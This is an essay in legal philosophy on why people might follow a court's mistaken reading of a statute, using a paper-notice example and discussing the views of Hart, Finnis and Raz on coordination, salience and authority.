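# Coordination and reliance as reasons to follow a court's reading of the law, even a mistaken one

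## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

When judges decide a dispute about a statute, they give its words a meaning, and lower courts, officials, firms and private people usually go by that meaning afterwards. Philosophers of law have long asked why they should, and whether the reason still holds when the judges have misread the statute. One answer is that judges are skilled at interpreting the law. Another is that people who must deal with one another need a common reading, and the court has supplied one. Here, the official reading is the meaning that a court with power to decide the matter has given to a legal text. A person's own reading is the meaning they would give the text by their own judgment.

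Suppose that a commercial statute lets a firm end a supply contract by giving notice in writing, and a high court has held that only notice on paper counts. A careful reader correctly finds that the statute's definition of writing includes electronic messages and that the judges overlooked it. Meanwhile, thousands of firms send paper notices, expect to receive them, and keep them in files that someone checks. The reader now has to send a notice, and e-mail would be quicker. What reason does the reader have to send it on paper?

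A court's expertise is a reason to follow its reading when it gives the reader grounds to doubt their own. High court judges are trained and hear argument from both sides, so a reader who disagrees with them should usually suspect that the mistake is the reader's. But here we assume that the reader's conclusion is correct. Once the reader has checked the definition and has no doubt left, the court's expertise gives them no further reason to follow its reading.

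Another reason to follow the court's reading is its power to punish. If the contract ends in litigation, the judge will rule that the e-mail did not count as notice, and the sender will owe money for goods it thought it had cancelled. Many lawyers would consider no other reason, and that may be enough for advising a client. But the threat is weaker when a lawsuit is less likely.

The remaining reason to follow the ruling is that other people plan around it. The supplier's clerk opens the post every morning but does not search the inbox for notices of termination, so an e-mailed notice may sit unread while the trucks keep coming. That would be true even if the two firms had agreed never to take each other to court. If the court stood by its ruling but every firm had drifted to e-mail and thrown out its paper trays, the judges would be as learned as before and just as able to void a notice,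 yet other people's plans would now favor e-mail. This report covers only the reason that comes from other people's plans. Lawyers speak of reliance when someone acts on the expectation that a reading will hold, and so loses if others depart from it. This reason matters most for a reader who has little use for the court's expertise, whether an unusually good lawyer or an AI agent that reads statutes better than judges do.

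### Authority

An expert has theoretical authority, which means that the expert's word is evidence of reasons that already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something about one's health. Practical authority is the power to give people new reasons for action by telling them what to do, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour on a road where 50 or 60 would have worked as well.

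Heidi Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), illustrates both with the example of an umbrella. If a friend who knows the weather advises you to take one, the advice is evidence that rain is coming, but your reasons for taking it are the rain and your dislike of getting wet. A mother who orders her son to take an umbrella intends the order to settle the matter by itself, whether or not he expects rain. The reason she gives him is what philosophers call content-independent, because it comes from who gave the order and would have applied equally if she had told him to leave the umbrella at home. The paper ruling also gives firms a content-independent reason, since they would have had the same kind of reason to use e-mail if the court had held that only e-mail counts.

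Advice does not change the balance of reasons. So if courts have only theoretical authority, a careful reader can set a ruling aside, as one can ignore a forecast after looking out of the window. Hurd thinks lawmakers can have only theoretical authority, because practical authority would require people to act against the balance of reasons as they see it, which she finds incoherent. She opens with a driver waiting at a red light at two in the morning, on a deserted boulevard with perfect visibility. Unlike the sender of notices, the driver has nobody planning around what they do, so coordination cannot explain why the driver waits.

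Joseph Raz, the best-known defender of practical authority, answered worries like Hurd's with a test he called the normal justification thesis. Under this test, an authority is legitimate for a person if they would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by acting on their own judgment of those reasons. For instance, a taxpayer who already has reason to pay a fair share of public costs will probably come closer to the right amount by paying the tax bill than by choosing a figure. The test applies to each person separately, so if only skill with statutes counted, a court might pass it for most firms but fail it for the careful reader. Raz also counted the ability to secure coordination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as calling a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities.

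He also claimed that a legitimate directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, which he called pre-emption. An employee whose manager has fixed the order of the day's jobs stops asking whether another order would be quicker, but would still consider a danger to life. If the paper ruling pre-empts in this way, the reader no longer weighs the speed of e-mail, whereas if it supplies only an ordinary reason, speed still counts and may sometimes outweigh it. The value of coordination may not be enough for pre-emption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political philosopher Leslie Green and Raz both argued that the value of contributing to a collective effort seems to support only an ordinary reason, to be weighed against others.

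### Coordination and salience

In the narrow, game-theoretic sense, a coordination problem is a game with two or more stable outcomes, in which everyone prefers matching the others to not matching. David Lewis gave the classic account in *Convention* (1969), building on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, two people want to meet but have not agreed on a place. A telephone call drops, and each caller must decide whether to ring back or wait. Drivers on a winding road care little whether they keep left or right, so long as the others do the same.

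Notice has the same form. The sender chooses between paper and e-mail, and the recipient chooses which to watch for. In each box below, the sender's payoff comes first and the recipient's second.

| | Recipient watches for paper | Recipient watches for e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses paper** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sender uses e-mail** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the same payoffs of one and zero to restate Lewis's basic game, in which two drivers each choose a side of the road. Both outcomes in which the drivers match are equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by switching alone. Lewis's coordination equilibrium also requires that neither would gain if the other switched, so each driver wants the other to stay put too. His full definition of a coordination problem requires that the parties' interests mostly coincide and that there be at least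 two coordination equilibria, each of which every party strictly prefers to what they would get by departing from it alone.

"Mostly" leaves room for some friction. A firm with no mail room would like everyone to use e-mail. In the telephone case each caller would like the other to pay for the second call, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives 2 to the one who waits, 1 to the one who rings and 0 to both if they fail to connect. That is still a coordination problem, because either way of connecting beats silence for both. (The legal philosopher John Finnis uses the phrase more widely, for any situation where joint action would bring large benefits and people must pick one pattern and keep to it, even if some of them dislike it.)

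The payoffs in the table don't determine which equilibrium people will reach. Richard McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, complains that legal scholars have overlooked this because of their attachment to the prisoners' dilemma. In that game, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. When played once, it therefore has a single equilibrium, and the payoffs alone predict the result. In a coordination game, history and culture also help determine the result. The contrast also explains how other people's plans can give someone a reason to act apart from punishment. A sender whose recipient watches for paper does better by using paper, even without the outside pressure a suspect would need to stay silent.

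When people cannot talk to each other, they often settle on one equilibrium because of its salience, meaning that it stands out and so they expect each other to choose it. Lewis reports that Schelling gave people new coordination problems, allowed them no communication and found that they often did much better than chance. They chose an option that was unique in some way they would all notice, even if it was uniquely bad. Precedent is a common source of salience, since people who found each other at some spot yesterday will try it again today. A precedent can have this effect however it arose, even if it came about by luck or is fictional. If I tell you a story about two people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, and we then lose each other in the same way, we may both go to Charles Street.

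A high court's published ruling is about as conspicuous as anything in commercial life. Firms that have never dealt with each other can each expect the other to know of it, and to expect the same of them. A misreading of the law can help people coordinate, just as an invented story can. A sender who wants a notice read needs to use the form that recipients expect, whether or not the statute really required it.

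In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), Margaret Gilbert doubted that rationality alone gives people a reason to choose the salient option. If people do let salience guide them, she argued, that is a fortunate fact about them, not a product of their rationality. Her doubt has some force right after a ruling, before anyone has acted on it. It has much less once firms have used paper for years, because that practice is plain evidence of what recipients watch for. With the payoffs in the table, the sender should use paper even without certainty, as long as the recipient is more likely than not to watch for it. Lewis gives examples with other payoffs in which the required confidence rises above 0.9.

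The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart noticed that some rules are important almost entirely because everyone follows the same one. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasted the rule against killing, where the act itself matters, with the rule of the road and the formalities for transferring land. Within limits, it does not matter which formalities the law prescribes, but it matters very much that there is one procedure people can easily identify. Paper notice belongs with the formalities, so it is a favorable example for anyone who argues from coordination. A misread statute about who may go to prison would be a harder case for that argument.

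### Final rulings and mistaken ones

In the same chapter, Hart distinguishes a final ruling from a correct one, which makes it possible to speak of a binding mistake. He imagines a game whose players keep the score themselves, applying the scoring rule honestly and mostly agreeing. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. This allows settlement, the ending of a disagreement about what to do by a decision that people follow whether or not they think it right. But the scorer may make an honest mistake, or be drunk, and record a run when the batsman never moved. A right of appeal doesn't remove this problem, because appeals must end with someone who can also err.

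The scorer's ruling is final because it counts toward the result whatever the players think, but it can still be wrong because the scorer's job is to apply the scoring rule. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion," in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer could not make a mistake, and a player who called out the score could only be guessing what the scorer would say. In the ordinary game, a player who protests that there was no run is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without official standing.

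The careful reader is in that player's position, and can have the better argument and still lose the case. Two rules apply, one about how to give notice and another about whose decision on notice counts. A lower court that insists on paper gets the first rule wrong but obeys the second, so there is no contradiction in saying that it was legally correct to follow a legally incorrect reading.

Some lawyers have denied that a court's reading of the law can be mistaken. Hart quotes an eighteenth-century bishop, Benjamin Hoadly, who held that the true lawgiver is whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws, not the person who first wrote them. The American jurist John Chipman Gray developed this view into a theory in *A Realist Conception of Law*. He argued that the law consists of the rules that courts lay down for determining rights and duties, and that it must not be confused with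 its sources. He allowed that a country's highest court may consist of half a dozen old men, some of them not very bright, but held that a rule they refuse to follow is still not law. If he was right, the law has required paper since the ruling, so the careful reader has misdescribed it and there is no mistaken reading for anyone to follow.

Hart replies that Gray's side has confused the scorer's final say with the scoring rule. Judges mostly try to follow the statutes and precedents they regard as binding, and they can fail. Yet he concedes that general words have clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park covers a motor-car, but nobody has decided whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because nobody thought of it. A judge who must decide such a case makes a choice, and where precedent is firm, that choice works much like rule-making delegated by a legislature.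 According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he held to this view in the postscript to the book's second edition (1994), where he says that judges fill gaps in the law through a limited power to create it. *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* finds two tasks in every authoritative interpretation, which are to ascertain what the law already is and to give a judgment that helps to settle what the law is. Sometimes the judgment changes the provision the judge set out to interpret.

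A court could rule that notice must be on paper without misreading the law. If a 1950 statute requires notice "in writing" without defining the phrase, and nobody has settled whether e-mail counts, a court that chooses paper makes new law, perhaps unwisely, but doesn't misread anything. In the original example, the statute includes a definition that covers electronic messages, and the judges missed it. They misstated existing law, and everyone followed the misstatement.

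Judges sometimes accuse one another of rewriting a law rather than interpreting it. James Grant's *Unconstitutional Interpretation* (2018) discusses *Evans v Attorney General*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court case. Section 53 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 allowed a member of the executive to override certain orders to disclose information, and the Attorney General had used it to withhold Prince Charles's letters to government ministers. Lord Neuberger and two colleagues read the section so narrowly that the override failed. Two other judges reached the same result by different reasoning. The two dissenters said that Lord Neuberger had rewritten the section rather than interpreted it.

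Grant takes that charge seriously and also sets out a strong answer to it, drawn from Hart's own theory. On that theory, the ultimate tests of what counts as law depend on what officials actually do. If judges accept readings that depart from a statute's meaning, then perhaps the tests do not require them to follow that meaning, or leave the point open, and a judge who disobeys the statute does not disobey the law. Grant thinks this answer is partly right and partly wrong. The part that is right complicates the example, because the paper ruling may have been a plain mistake when the court gave it and have become the law after every court had applied it for twenty years.

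The reader can still ask why anyone should follow the ruling. If it misstated the law, the statute permits e-mail, so the reader can ask why the notice must be printed. If the ruling made new law, or has since become law, the reader can no longer say that the law permits e-mail, but can still ask why a rule that better judges would have laid down differently should decide how to send a notice. Replying that it is the law now doesn't answer that question. Grant likewise separates identifying the law from deciding whether to apply it, which he regards as ultimately a moral question. The two cases differ in what weighs against using paper. Following a misstatement goes against what the legislature enacted, while following a poor choice in a gap in the law gives up only the advantages of a better one. In both cases, the supplier's clerk opens the post, which is a reason to send the notice on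 paper.

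## Finnis: law as the way a society settles on one plan

Sending notice on paper costs a firm very little, and once paper is the practice, no firm gains by using anything else. But when a court settles the meaning of a statute, as with many tax or pollution rulings, some people must pay more than they would under a rival reading, and they might do better by quietly ignoring the ruling. John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, first argued in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that the need for coordination gives people a moral reason to follow the law even then. In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis (1985) applied the argument to a polluted river and a farmer who thinks the law against polluting it is a mistake.

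Finnis thinks legal theory has the narrow job of explaining why people have reason to act on a rule their society has settled on, even when they don't agree that the choice was correct. Political philosophers, by contrast, try to say which rules would be fair or beneficial. Finnis warns legal theorists not to assume that political questions have no right answers, but people who disagree about the answers still have to live under one set of rules.

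### Unanimity or authority

According to Finnis, a group can coordinate what its members do in only two ways, by unanimity or by authority. Five friends planning a trip either all agree on a destination or accept the choice of some person or procedure, such as a vote. Finnis counts an exchange of promises as unanimity, since there is no promise until both sides agree on its content. If one side later regrets the deal, it will hold only if they rely on authority, either by both accepting a rule that promises bind or by having someone else hold them to it.

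Picking a plan and carrying it out are therefore separate problems. A village might vote unanimously on Monday to dig a drainage ditch, and half the villagers might regret it by Thursday. If they dig anyway because of the vote, they are treating it as authoritative. So a group may need authority to carry out even a unanimous decision.

Finnis agrees that selfishness and foolishness are reasons people need authority, but he argues in the book that intelligence and dedication increase the need. Clever, devoted members of a group keep finding new ways to reach its goals, several of which may be good. A hardworking committee of parents may come up with six sensible timetables for a school that can run only one. He thinks unanimity is out of reach in a whole political community, where almost everything people care about is at stake.

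For Finnis, to treat a decision as authoritative is to take it as enough reason to act even when you can see no other good reason, or would have chosen differently. He argues that authority presumptively belongs to whoever can settle coordination problems for the community, meaning whoever's word most people will in fact follow over any rival's. He relies on this ability rather than the usual appeal to consent or a social contract. Rulers who use that position for thoroughly unreasonable ends can lose their claim to authority. Where accepted constitutional rules determine who holds an office, people should normally follow that person and not a usurper.

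### Four plans for one river

Joseph Raz introduced the river example to argue that people's reason to keep a river clean comes from the practice of keeping it clean, whether or not any law requires it. Finnis replied that a clean river isn't the only good at stake. People of good will could want any of four schemes, which he labels S1 to S4.

| Scheme | What people may do | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
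| **S1, clean river** | Put no waste in the river | Cheap drinking water, fish and plants, play, beauty |
| **S2, open sewer** | Dump waste freely | Cheapest disposal for producers, no cost of policing |
| **S3, paid disposal** | Dump any amount for a fee | Some of the savings of S2, plus money for other water supplies and health services |
| **S4, limited disposal** | Dump waste within policed limits | Some fish, some beauty and little infection, less than in S1 but much more than in S2 or S3 |

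Suppose a quarter of the population favors each scheme and each person acts on their own favorite. People who want a clean river keep their waste out of it, but it still stinks because of everyone else's. Those who prefer limits observe them but don't save the fish. Those who would pay for disposal send in too little money for a new water supply. Finnis concludes that none of the schemes brings significant benefits if only 25 percent comply. Nearly everyone has to act on the same scheme, even though three-quarters of them would have preferred another. They will do so only if nearly all of them agree that they should conform to whichever scheme the community's decision process selects.

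The argument is weakest for the open sewer. A factory that dumps its waste in the river saves money whatever the neighbors do, and Finnis says this scheme involves coordination only "to a limited extent." If nobody selects a scheme, the river becomes a sewer, and the quarter of the population that wanted one gets most of what it hoped for. As far as the river goes, these people have no reason to want an authority to choose. Finnis needs something besides the benefits of a well-run river to show why they should comply with a ban.

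Choosing a scheme also raises what Finnis calls a framework problem, which is how the community should decide such questions. Even after a vote, people must keep accepting that the past choice settles the matter for the present. Otherwise every dissatisfied group could reopen it.

Whether people need to comply can't depend on whether the process has picked the scheme that the community prefers, because there may be no such scheme. Finnis draws on a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that any fair method of combining individual preferences will sometimes rank the options in a circle. Suppose that one voter ranks the clean river first, limited disposal second and the sewer last. A second ranks them limited, sewer, clean, and a third ranks them sewer, clean, limited. Two of the three voters prefer clean to limited, two prefer limited to sewer, and two prefer sewer to clean,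 so whichever scheme they adopt, a majority would rather have a different one.

He also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who showed that most voters can be on the losing side of most votes. For example, five people vote on three proposals. Two of them support all three, while each of the other three supports a different one and opposes the rest. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, yet three of the five people lose two of the three votes. So citizens can't count on fair voting to give them what they want more often than not.

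### The farmer who thinks the law mistaken

A farmer on the riverbank believes that ending pollution is bad policy because it will burden exporters whose foreign competitors face no such rules and will cost the farm money. While a ban is only a campaign's goal, Finnis thinks the farmer has no sufficient reason to go along with it, even if the government runs the campaign. It also doesn't matter if many neighbors have already stopped polluting, since the farmer may think their practice is misguided too.

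Once the legislature passes a ban, the farmer can reason differently. The law protects the farm from damage, makes buyers pay for its produce, and supports farm prices with tax money. Someone who takes those benefits should accept the burdens too, even when they could gain by secretly disobeying. The farmer also thinks votes by elected representatives are a useful and fair way to settle national issues, and expects others to obey when a vote goes the farmer's way. So the farmer complies, while still believing the ban is bad for both the country and the farm.

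Finnis argues that fairness favors the law over the campaign because the law is a "seamless web," whose subjects may not pick and choose among its requirements. The law that bans the waste also forbids the neighbors to burn down the farmer's barn and makes strangers pay the taxes that fund the price support. Even if the farmer changes jobs, retires or falls ill, the law will still link them to other people. A farmer who obeys only the laws they agree with claims a freedom they would not want their buyers to have. The campaigners may have done nothing for the farmer by campaigning, but as fellow subjects of the law they carry burdens of their own for the good of the same community.

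Finnis thinks that a whole legal system can be salient, not just a single option. People can look to the law for an answer to any coordination problem, whether about rivers, roads or wills. Being conspicuous doesn't by itself justify the law's special place, since a campaign with enough billboards would be conspicuous too. He argues that the law deserves that place because it can produce clear solutions quickly as new problems arise, its rules are stable and general, and its procedures restrain both free riders and self-interested officials.

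He calls these the values of the rule of law, which his book sets out as eight requirements. Rules should apply only to the future and be possible to obey, public, clear, stable and consistent with one another. Orders for particular situations should follow such rules. Officials should be accountable for following the law, and should apply it consistently and according to its "tenor," or general sense.

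Coordination explains why the community needs one scheme for the river, but not why this farmer should comply, because one farm's waste probably won't decide whether the river is clean. Fairness has to supply that reason, and a skeptic can dispute it. The farmer never asked to join the arrangement, has already given something in return for the law's protection by paying taxes and keeping contracts, and might deny owing anything more. Finnis replies that a fair method of relating burdens to benefits, maintained among strangers over a lifetime, is itself a good that the farmer shares in, and that only a legal order can promise it. A farmer who values that good will comply even when nobody is watching, but one who doesn't may care only about being caught by inspectors.

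The reason to comply has limits. In *Law and What I Truly Should Decide*, Finnis (2003) treats a reasonable law as decisive unless a competing moral obligation is so weighty that anyone with the community's good in mind would accept that it comes first. A law can also lose this decisive force if it is unreasonable enough. In his book, he adds that although lawyers treat every legal obligation as equally binding, the moral obligation to obey the law varies in strength, because some subjects need legal regulation more than others and some breaches do more damage to the legal order.

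### Why game theory leaves the farmer out

Finnis points out that in a coordination game in the narrow sense, players who know which option is salient have no motive, selfish or altruistic, to choose another, and doing so would be more irrational than wrong. The farmer, by contrast, has an intelligible motive to deviate, because dumping the waste would save money, and must decide whether to act on it. Many people along the river would rather have no scheme at all than the one the legislature chose, so a game in which everyone prefers any solution to none cannot represent them.

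Finnis blames the assumption that each player can rank all the outcomes completely and consistently. He thinks real choices often involve goods with no common measure. One river policy may be best for clean water, another for low running costs, and another for honest administration. Likewise, obeying the law may be better for fairness and long-term security, while disobeying is better for immediate satisfaction. People who obey have chosen to put fairness first, and they could have chosen otherwise, because there is no single scale on which obedience scores higher.

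Finnis doesn't think the prisoners' dilemma explains law either, although it does include a temptation to cheat. Purely self-interested players would have reason to support enforceable rules against cheating and then to break them in secret. Making the players altruistic doesn't always solve the problem, since two people who each try to raise the other's payoff can both end up worse off than two selfish people would. The players need to care about reaching a fair outcome, and they need a procedure that coordinates their choices.

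Finnis uses "coordination problem" in a wide sense rather than the game-theoretic one. A coordination problem exists, in his sense, whenever joint action would bring many people significant benefits that they could not practically get otherwise, and they share enough of an interest to find some form of joint action attractive. The problem is to select one pattern of action in a way that leads people to follow it. The definition does not require everyone to gain, or to prefer the selected pattern to none, so it covers the river and the choice between paper and e-mail.

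A note in his book extends the idea to disputes that are close to zero-sum. A creditor and a debtor in court have opposed interests, but Finnis thinks a legislator or judge should not treat the rule they need as a matter of pure conflict. Either of them might have been in the other's position, so creditors and debtors share an interest in limiting what the losing side can lose.

Before the article appeared, the philosopher Leslie Green had objected, in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983), that true coordination problems need no authority, because people who know the salient solution already have every reason to adopt it. For instance, two friends can use a published timetable to choose a train without thinking that the railway has any right to command them.

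Finnis accepts the point about the narrow sense and cites Green in support of it. He replies that the criticism rests on confusing two senses of "coordination problem" and so does not address his argument, which used the wide sense. He admits that his book should have drawn the distinction much more explicitly.

The reply works, but it makes the argument depend partly on fairness. In the narrow sense, a sender has reason enough to use paper because recipients watch for it. In the wide sense, joint action may bring great benefits to the community without giving a particular person any reason to join in, so fairness has to supply one. A critic could say that the reason to join in then comes from fairness rather than coordination. Finnis comes close to agreeing, since he says at the outset that he will appeal to a full conception of fairness to explain how an unwise law can bind. A firm that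 rejects his account of fairness still has a reason to send paper notices, but it may have none, apart from avoiding punishment, to keep its waste out of the river.

Duke (2013) finds a related weakness in how Finnis describes the common good. Finnis emphasizes its instrumental role as a set of conditions that help people pursue their own aims. According to Duke, this exposes him to Raz's objections that some laws make no moral difference and that coordination often needs no government. Duke sees a stronger defense in passages where Finnis suggests that the common good is part of each person's own good, though Duke grants that this view is more contentious. In a postscript to the book's second edition, Finnis conceded that he had made the common good at least seem instrumental and had left out that a community's flourishing is valuable in itself.

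### From a statute to a court's reading of it

Finnis asks how a community selects a solution, why the solution counts once selected, and what people must do to maintain it while they carry it out. He does not require legal theorists to ask whether the solution was the best one. The same approach would apply to a court's reading of a statute. Even if someone shows that the judges should have read the statute differently, their reading may still count.

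Finnis's 1985 article lists judgments, alongside customs and enactments, as ways of selecting a scheme that people must go on treating as authoritative, and his 2003 lecture covers rules that are "enacted or judicially pronounced." In the book, he uses "legislator" to include judges with a creative role, such as common-law judges. He says it will typically be the courts' job to interpret a rule and rule on its scope. He also wants judges to be restrained in adopting new interpretations, because a sudden change can subject people to a rule they had no chance to plan for. The old legal maxims he quotes in favor of stability include *communis error facit jus* (a common error makes law).

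Most of these remarks apply to a court filling a gap in the law, where a judge can pick one reasonable reading much as a legislature picks a scheme for a river. Apart from the maxim, they don't address a court that has overlooked a definition in the statute, so using the argument to support following such a ruling extends Finnis's view.

In the book's account, a law-abiding person reasons that the common good requires us to be law-abiding, that where the law makes an act obligatory the only way to be law-abiding is to do it, and that we therefore need to do it. The difficulty is that this reasoning doesn't settle what the law has made obligatory when the statute allows e-mail and the court insists on paper. The careful reader can use the same argument against the court, since the legislature has already selected a solution and everyone should keep to it.

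Finnis's own account offers an answer, because people may need to settle on one reading of a statute as well as on the statute itself. Suppose the legislature has chosen limited disposal and has banned "harmful" waste from the river. Four groups of firms sincerely read "harmful" in four different ways. If each follows its own reading, the river may be little better off than under four rival statutes, even though one group has read the statute correctly. The community needs some way to settle disputes about meaning. If people generally accept the high court's rulings over any rival reading, the court meets Finnis's basic test for authority, at least presumptively.

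The farmer's reasoning is harder to apply to a court's mistake. The farmer accepts having lost a fair vote, but someone who thinks the court misread the statute can say that their side won the vote and then lost because of the judges' mistake. They might still accept that courts are a fair way to settle disputes about meaning, since both sides can argue their case and the next ruling may favor them. But the rule of law, which is supposed to earn the legal system its special place, requires officials to apply the law according to its tenor. One honest misreading does little damage to that, and correcting it after years of practice would make the law less stable. A court that misread statutes often, or to help its friends, would give people much less reason to look to it for solutions.

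Finnis's point about intelligence also has less force when a statute has one correct reading. Clever people may think of many good plans for a river, and further thought may not lead them to agree on one. But if a statute's definition is clear, perfectly careful readers could all reach the same answer and coordinate on it without a court, provided each expected the others to do so. The case for following a mistaken official reading therefore depends on actual readers disagreeing or being unable to be confident of one another's conclusions.

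## Raz: the law binds where it brings coordination about

Finnis holds that everyone living under a reasonably just legal system has a moral obligation to obey each of its laws unless they have a weighty excuse. Joseph Raz thought people should consider each law separately and ask what it changes. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) replied to Finnis's article on the polluted river, which appeared in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that law can bring about coordination and that people should obey it when it does, but he denied that this establishes a general obligation to obey.

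If Raz is right, whether a careful reader should follow a mistaken ruling depends on what that reader knows and what other people will do. The answer can differ between two readers of the same ruling and can change over time.

### Laws that change nothing

Raz starts with the examples of murder and rape. Decent people refrain from both for reasons that have nothing to do with the law, and he writes that he would feel insulted if anyone suggested that he refrained out of an obligation to obey it. A legal system's justice depends partly on its laws demanding what people already ought to do. So the more just the laws are, the more reason people have to conform to them (to act as they require), and the less that reason has to do with obeying them (acting that way because the law requires it).

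Raz admits that this overstates the case, because some laws do change what people ought to do. But nobody disputes that people are obliged to obey some laws. To refute a general obligation to obey the law, he only has to show that some central laws, such as those against murder, rape and enslavement, do not change what people ought to do.

These laws are still useful. They threaten people whom moral reasons fail to move, and they reassure everyone else that the unscrupulous won't exploit them. Raz thinks a government could do this without having authority over anyone. It could hire guards under ordinary contracts, since stopping a murderer is justified without a statute. Governments also achieve a lot by building roads, employing people and choosing suppliers, as when they give contracts only to equal-opportunity employers. So the need for government does not show that everyone must obey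 all its laws.

The same distinction applies to a court's mistakes. Suppose a court misreads a food statute and holds that it bans a toxic dye, which the statute doesn't mention. A grocer who knows the dye is toxic should not sell it, but would have had the same reason not to sell it if the court had read the statute correctly. The grocer conforms to the ruling without having any reason to obey it.

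### Three cases in which the law makes a difference

Raz describes three typical situations in which ordinary citizens do have an obligation to obey. In the first, a worker uses tools that could injure passers-by. The government has issued regulations on what equipment and precautions to use, and the worker should follow them because the experts who wrote them have much more reliable judgment than the worker does.

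The second case concerns popular beauty spots. Everyone has reason to preserve the countryside, which would be better off if nobody had barbecues there. But everybody does, and the damage is so bad that one more barbecue makes no difference. Then the government bans barbecues except in a few designated places. Because the ban might reverse the trend, people now have an obligation to obey it.

In the third case, an opponent of nuclear power could block the roads to the site of a new plant. The blockade would be illegal, and any success would encourage others to break the law whenever they thought they could force the government to change its policies. The protester still considers the government relatively just, and so has an obligation not to undermine its ability to do good.

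Other considerations can override the obligation in all three cases. Raz finds authority only in the tools and barbecue cases, where the government knows best or can best arrange matters, so people should accept its instructions. The protester's reason is different, because someone outside the government's authority could have it too. A foreign state might refrain from some action to avoid undermining a useful government, although it has no duty to obey that government.

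Some philosophers use the nuclear case to cover laws that the other two cases don't. They argue that breaking a law weakens the legal system even if the law draws on no expertise and coordinates nothing. Raz replies that many breaches do weaken it, but many don't. An offense that nobody ever discovers does not make the government less effective, and a breach of contract that affects one private person usually doesn't either.

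This bears on the firm that wants to end its supply contract by e-mail. The firm is dealing with a single supplier, and its choice is unlikely to affect anyone's respect for the courts. The court's expertise doesn't count either, given that the reader is right about the statute. Coordination is the only possible reason left for following the court's reading.

### Why the expert has to give up barbecues too

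Raz accepts that expertise can release a person from the law's authority. He writes that if he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him regarding their safety. He compares the law in such matters to a knowledgeable friend. People can take the friend's advice, but they can also study the problem themselves or ask another friend who knows the subject. The law therefore has more authority over some people than over others.

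The expert on pharmaceuticals can set the regulations aside because the reasons behind them don't depend on how many other people comply. A contaminated batch of medicine poisons whoever takes it, no matter how careful other manufacturers have been. The expert needs to know what makes a batch safe, and we are assuming that the expert knows this better than the regulators do.

How strong a reason someone has to give up barbecues, or whether they have one at all, depends on what other people do or are likely to do. Suppose that a thousand groups light fires on a hillside every weekend. The ground is already bare, so one more fire has no grass to burn. Then officials ban the fires, 950 of the groups stop, and the grass starts to grow back. Now a single fire leaves a scar. A botanist who knows more about grass than anyone in the government has the same reason to stop as everyone else, because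 the ban made the other groups stop, which her knowledge alone could not do. This is true even if the officials who wrote the ban knew very little botany.

Raz's normal justification thesis gives different results for the two experts. The pharmaceuticals expert would do worse by following the regulations than by acting on the reasons for making medicines safe, so the regulations have no authority over that person. The botanist, who has reason to protect the hillside, couldn't do so alone and does better by going along with the ban. (It is less clear that the botanist has to treat the ban as an authority, as opposed to a sign of what others will do, a point on which Donald Regan later challenged Raz.)

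Raz notes that he uses "coordination" in its ordinary sense, which is broader than the game theorists' sense. In a game theorist's coordination game, nobody gains by being the exception. The barbecue case fits only the broader sense, because some people on the hillside would most like to have the only barbecue there. So the ban's moral force depends on people already having a reason to care for the countryside.

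That fits the general theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Finnis's account of the book in *Joseph Raz* (2025), a memoir for the British Academy, governments that coordinate large populations help people carry out moral duties they owe one another, such as respecting one another's safety.

Raz returned to the theory twenty years later in *The Problem of Authority*, where he describes the problem as whether anything can justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Many critics had found his answer implausible, and he grants that it may look too thin, but he modifies parts of it and defends the rest. Applied to a court, the problem is why someone who reads statutes better than the judges should submit to their reading. One answer, suggested by the barbecue case, is that a court can get thousands of people to act alike without being especially good at reading statutes,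 because the two tasks take different abilities.

A single law can draw on both expertise and coordination. Suppose a regulation limits an impurity in a medicine and also requires labels to give doses in milligrams. An expert may know that the limit is stricter than safety requires, and can disregard it as far as safety goes. But nurses expect milligrams, so an expert who used another unit could cause an overdose. The expert's knowledge therefore removes the safety reason for following the limit, but not the coordination reason for using milligrams.

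The same goes for rulings. Judges might insist on paper notices partly because they believe e-mail is easy to forge. A security engineer may know they are wrong about the system two firms use, and the careful reader knows they are wrong about the statute, but neither kind of knowledge changes where the recipient checks for notices.

### Rules made simple for everyone

Raz sets two limits on the argument from coordination. First, many laws, including those against murder and reckless conduct, do not coordinate anything. Second, a law that does coordinate may not be the most accurate statement of what coordination requires. Such a law addresses masses of people, and courts and officials have to administer it, so its drafters also want a rule that people can easily understand and that gives officials few opportunities for corruption or harassment.

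Someone who understands the situation may therefore have reason to do more than the law requires. Some details of the law may also be there only because the rule had to be simple, and Raz thinks individuals who don't face the lawmakers' problems sometimes have no reason to follow them.

For example, the ban on barbecues might cover every kind of cooking flame because rangers can't inspect each stove. A walker who sets a small gas stove on bare rock does no damage, and may have no reason to comply with the ban. The walker may also have good reason to carry home the charcoal that other visitors left behind, although no regulation requires it.

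Reading a statute carefully doesn't give someone the same freedom as the walker. The walker is free to use the stove because of what they know about the rock, the grass and the purpose of the ban. The careful reader knows what the legislature enacted, but can't tell from that whether a particular supplier checks its e-mail. A mediocre lawyer who has called the supplier and learned that someone checks the inbox every hour is in a better position to depart from the ruling than a brilliant one who hasn't called.

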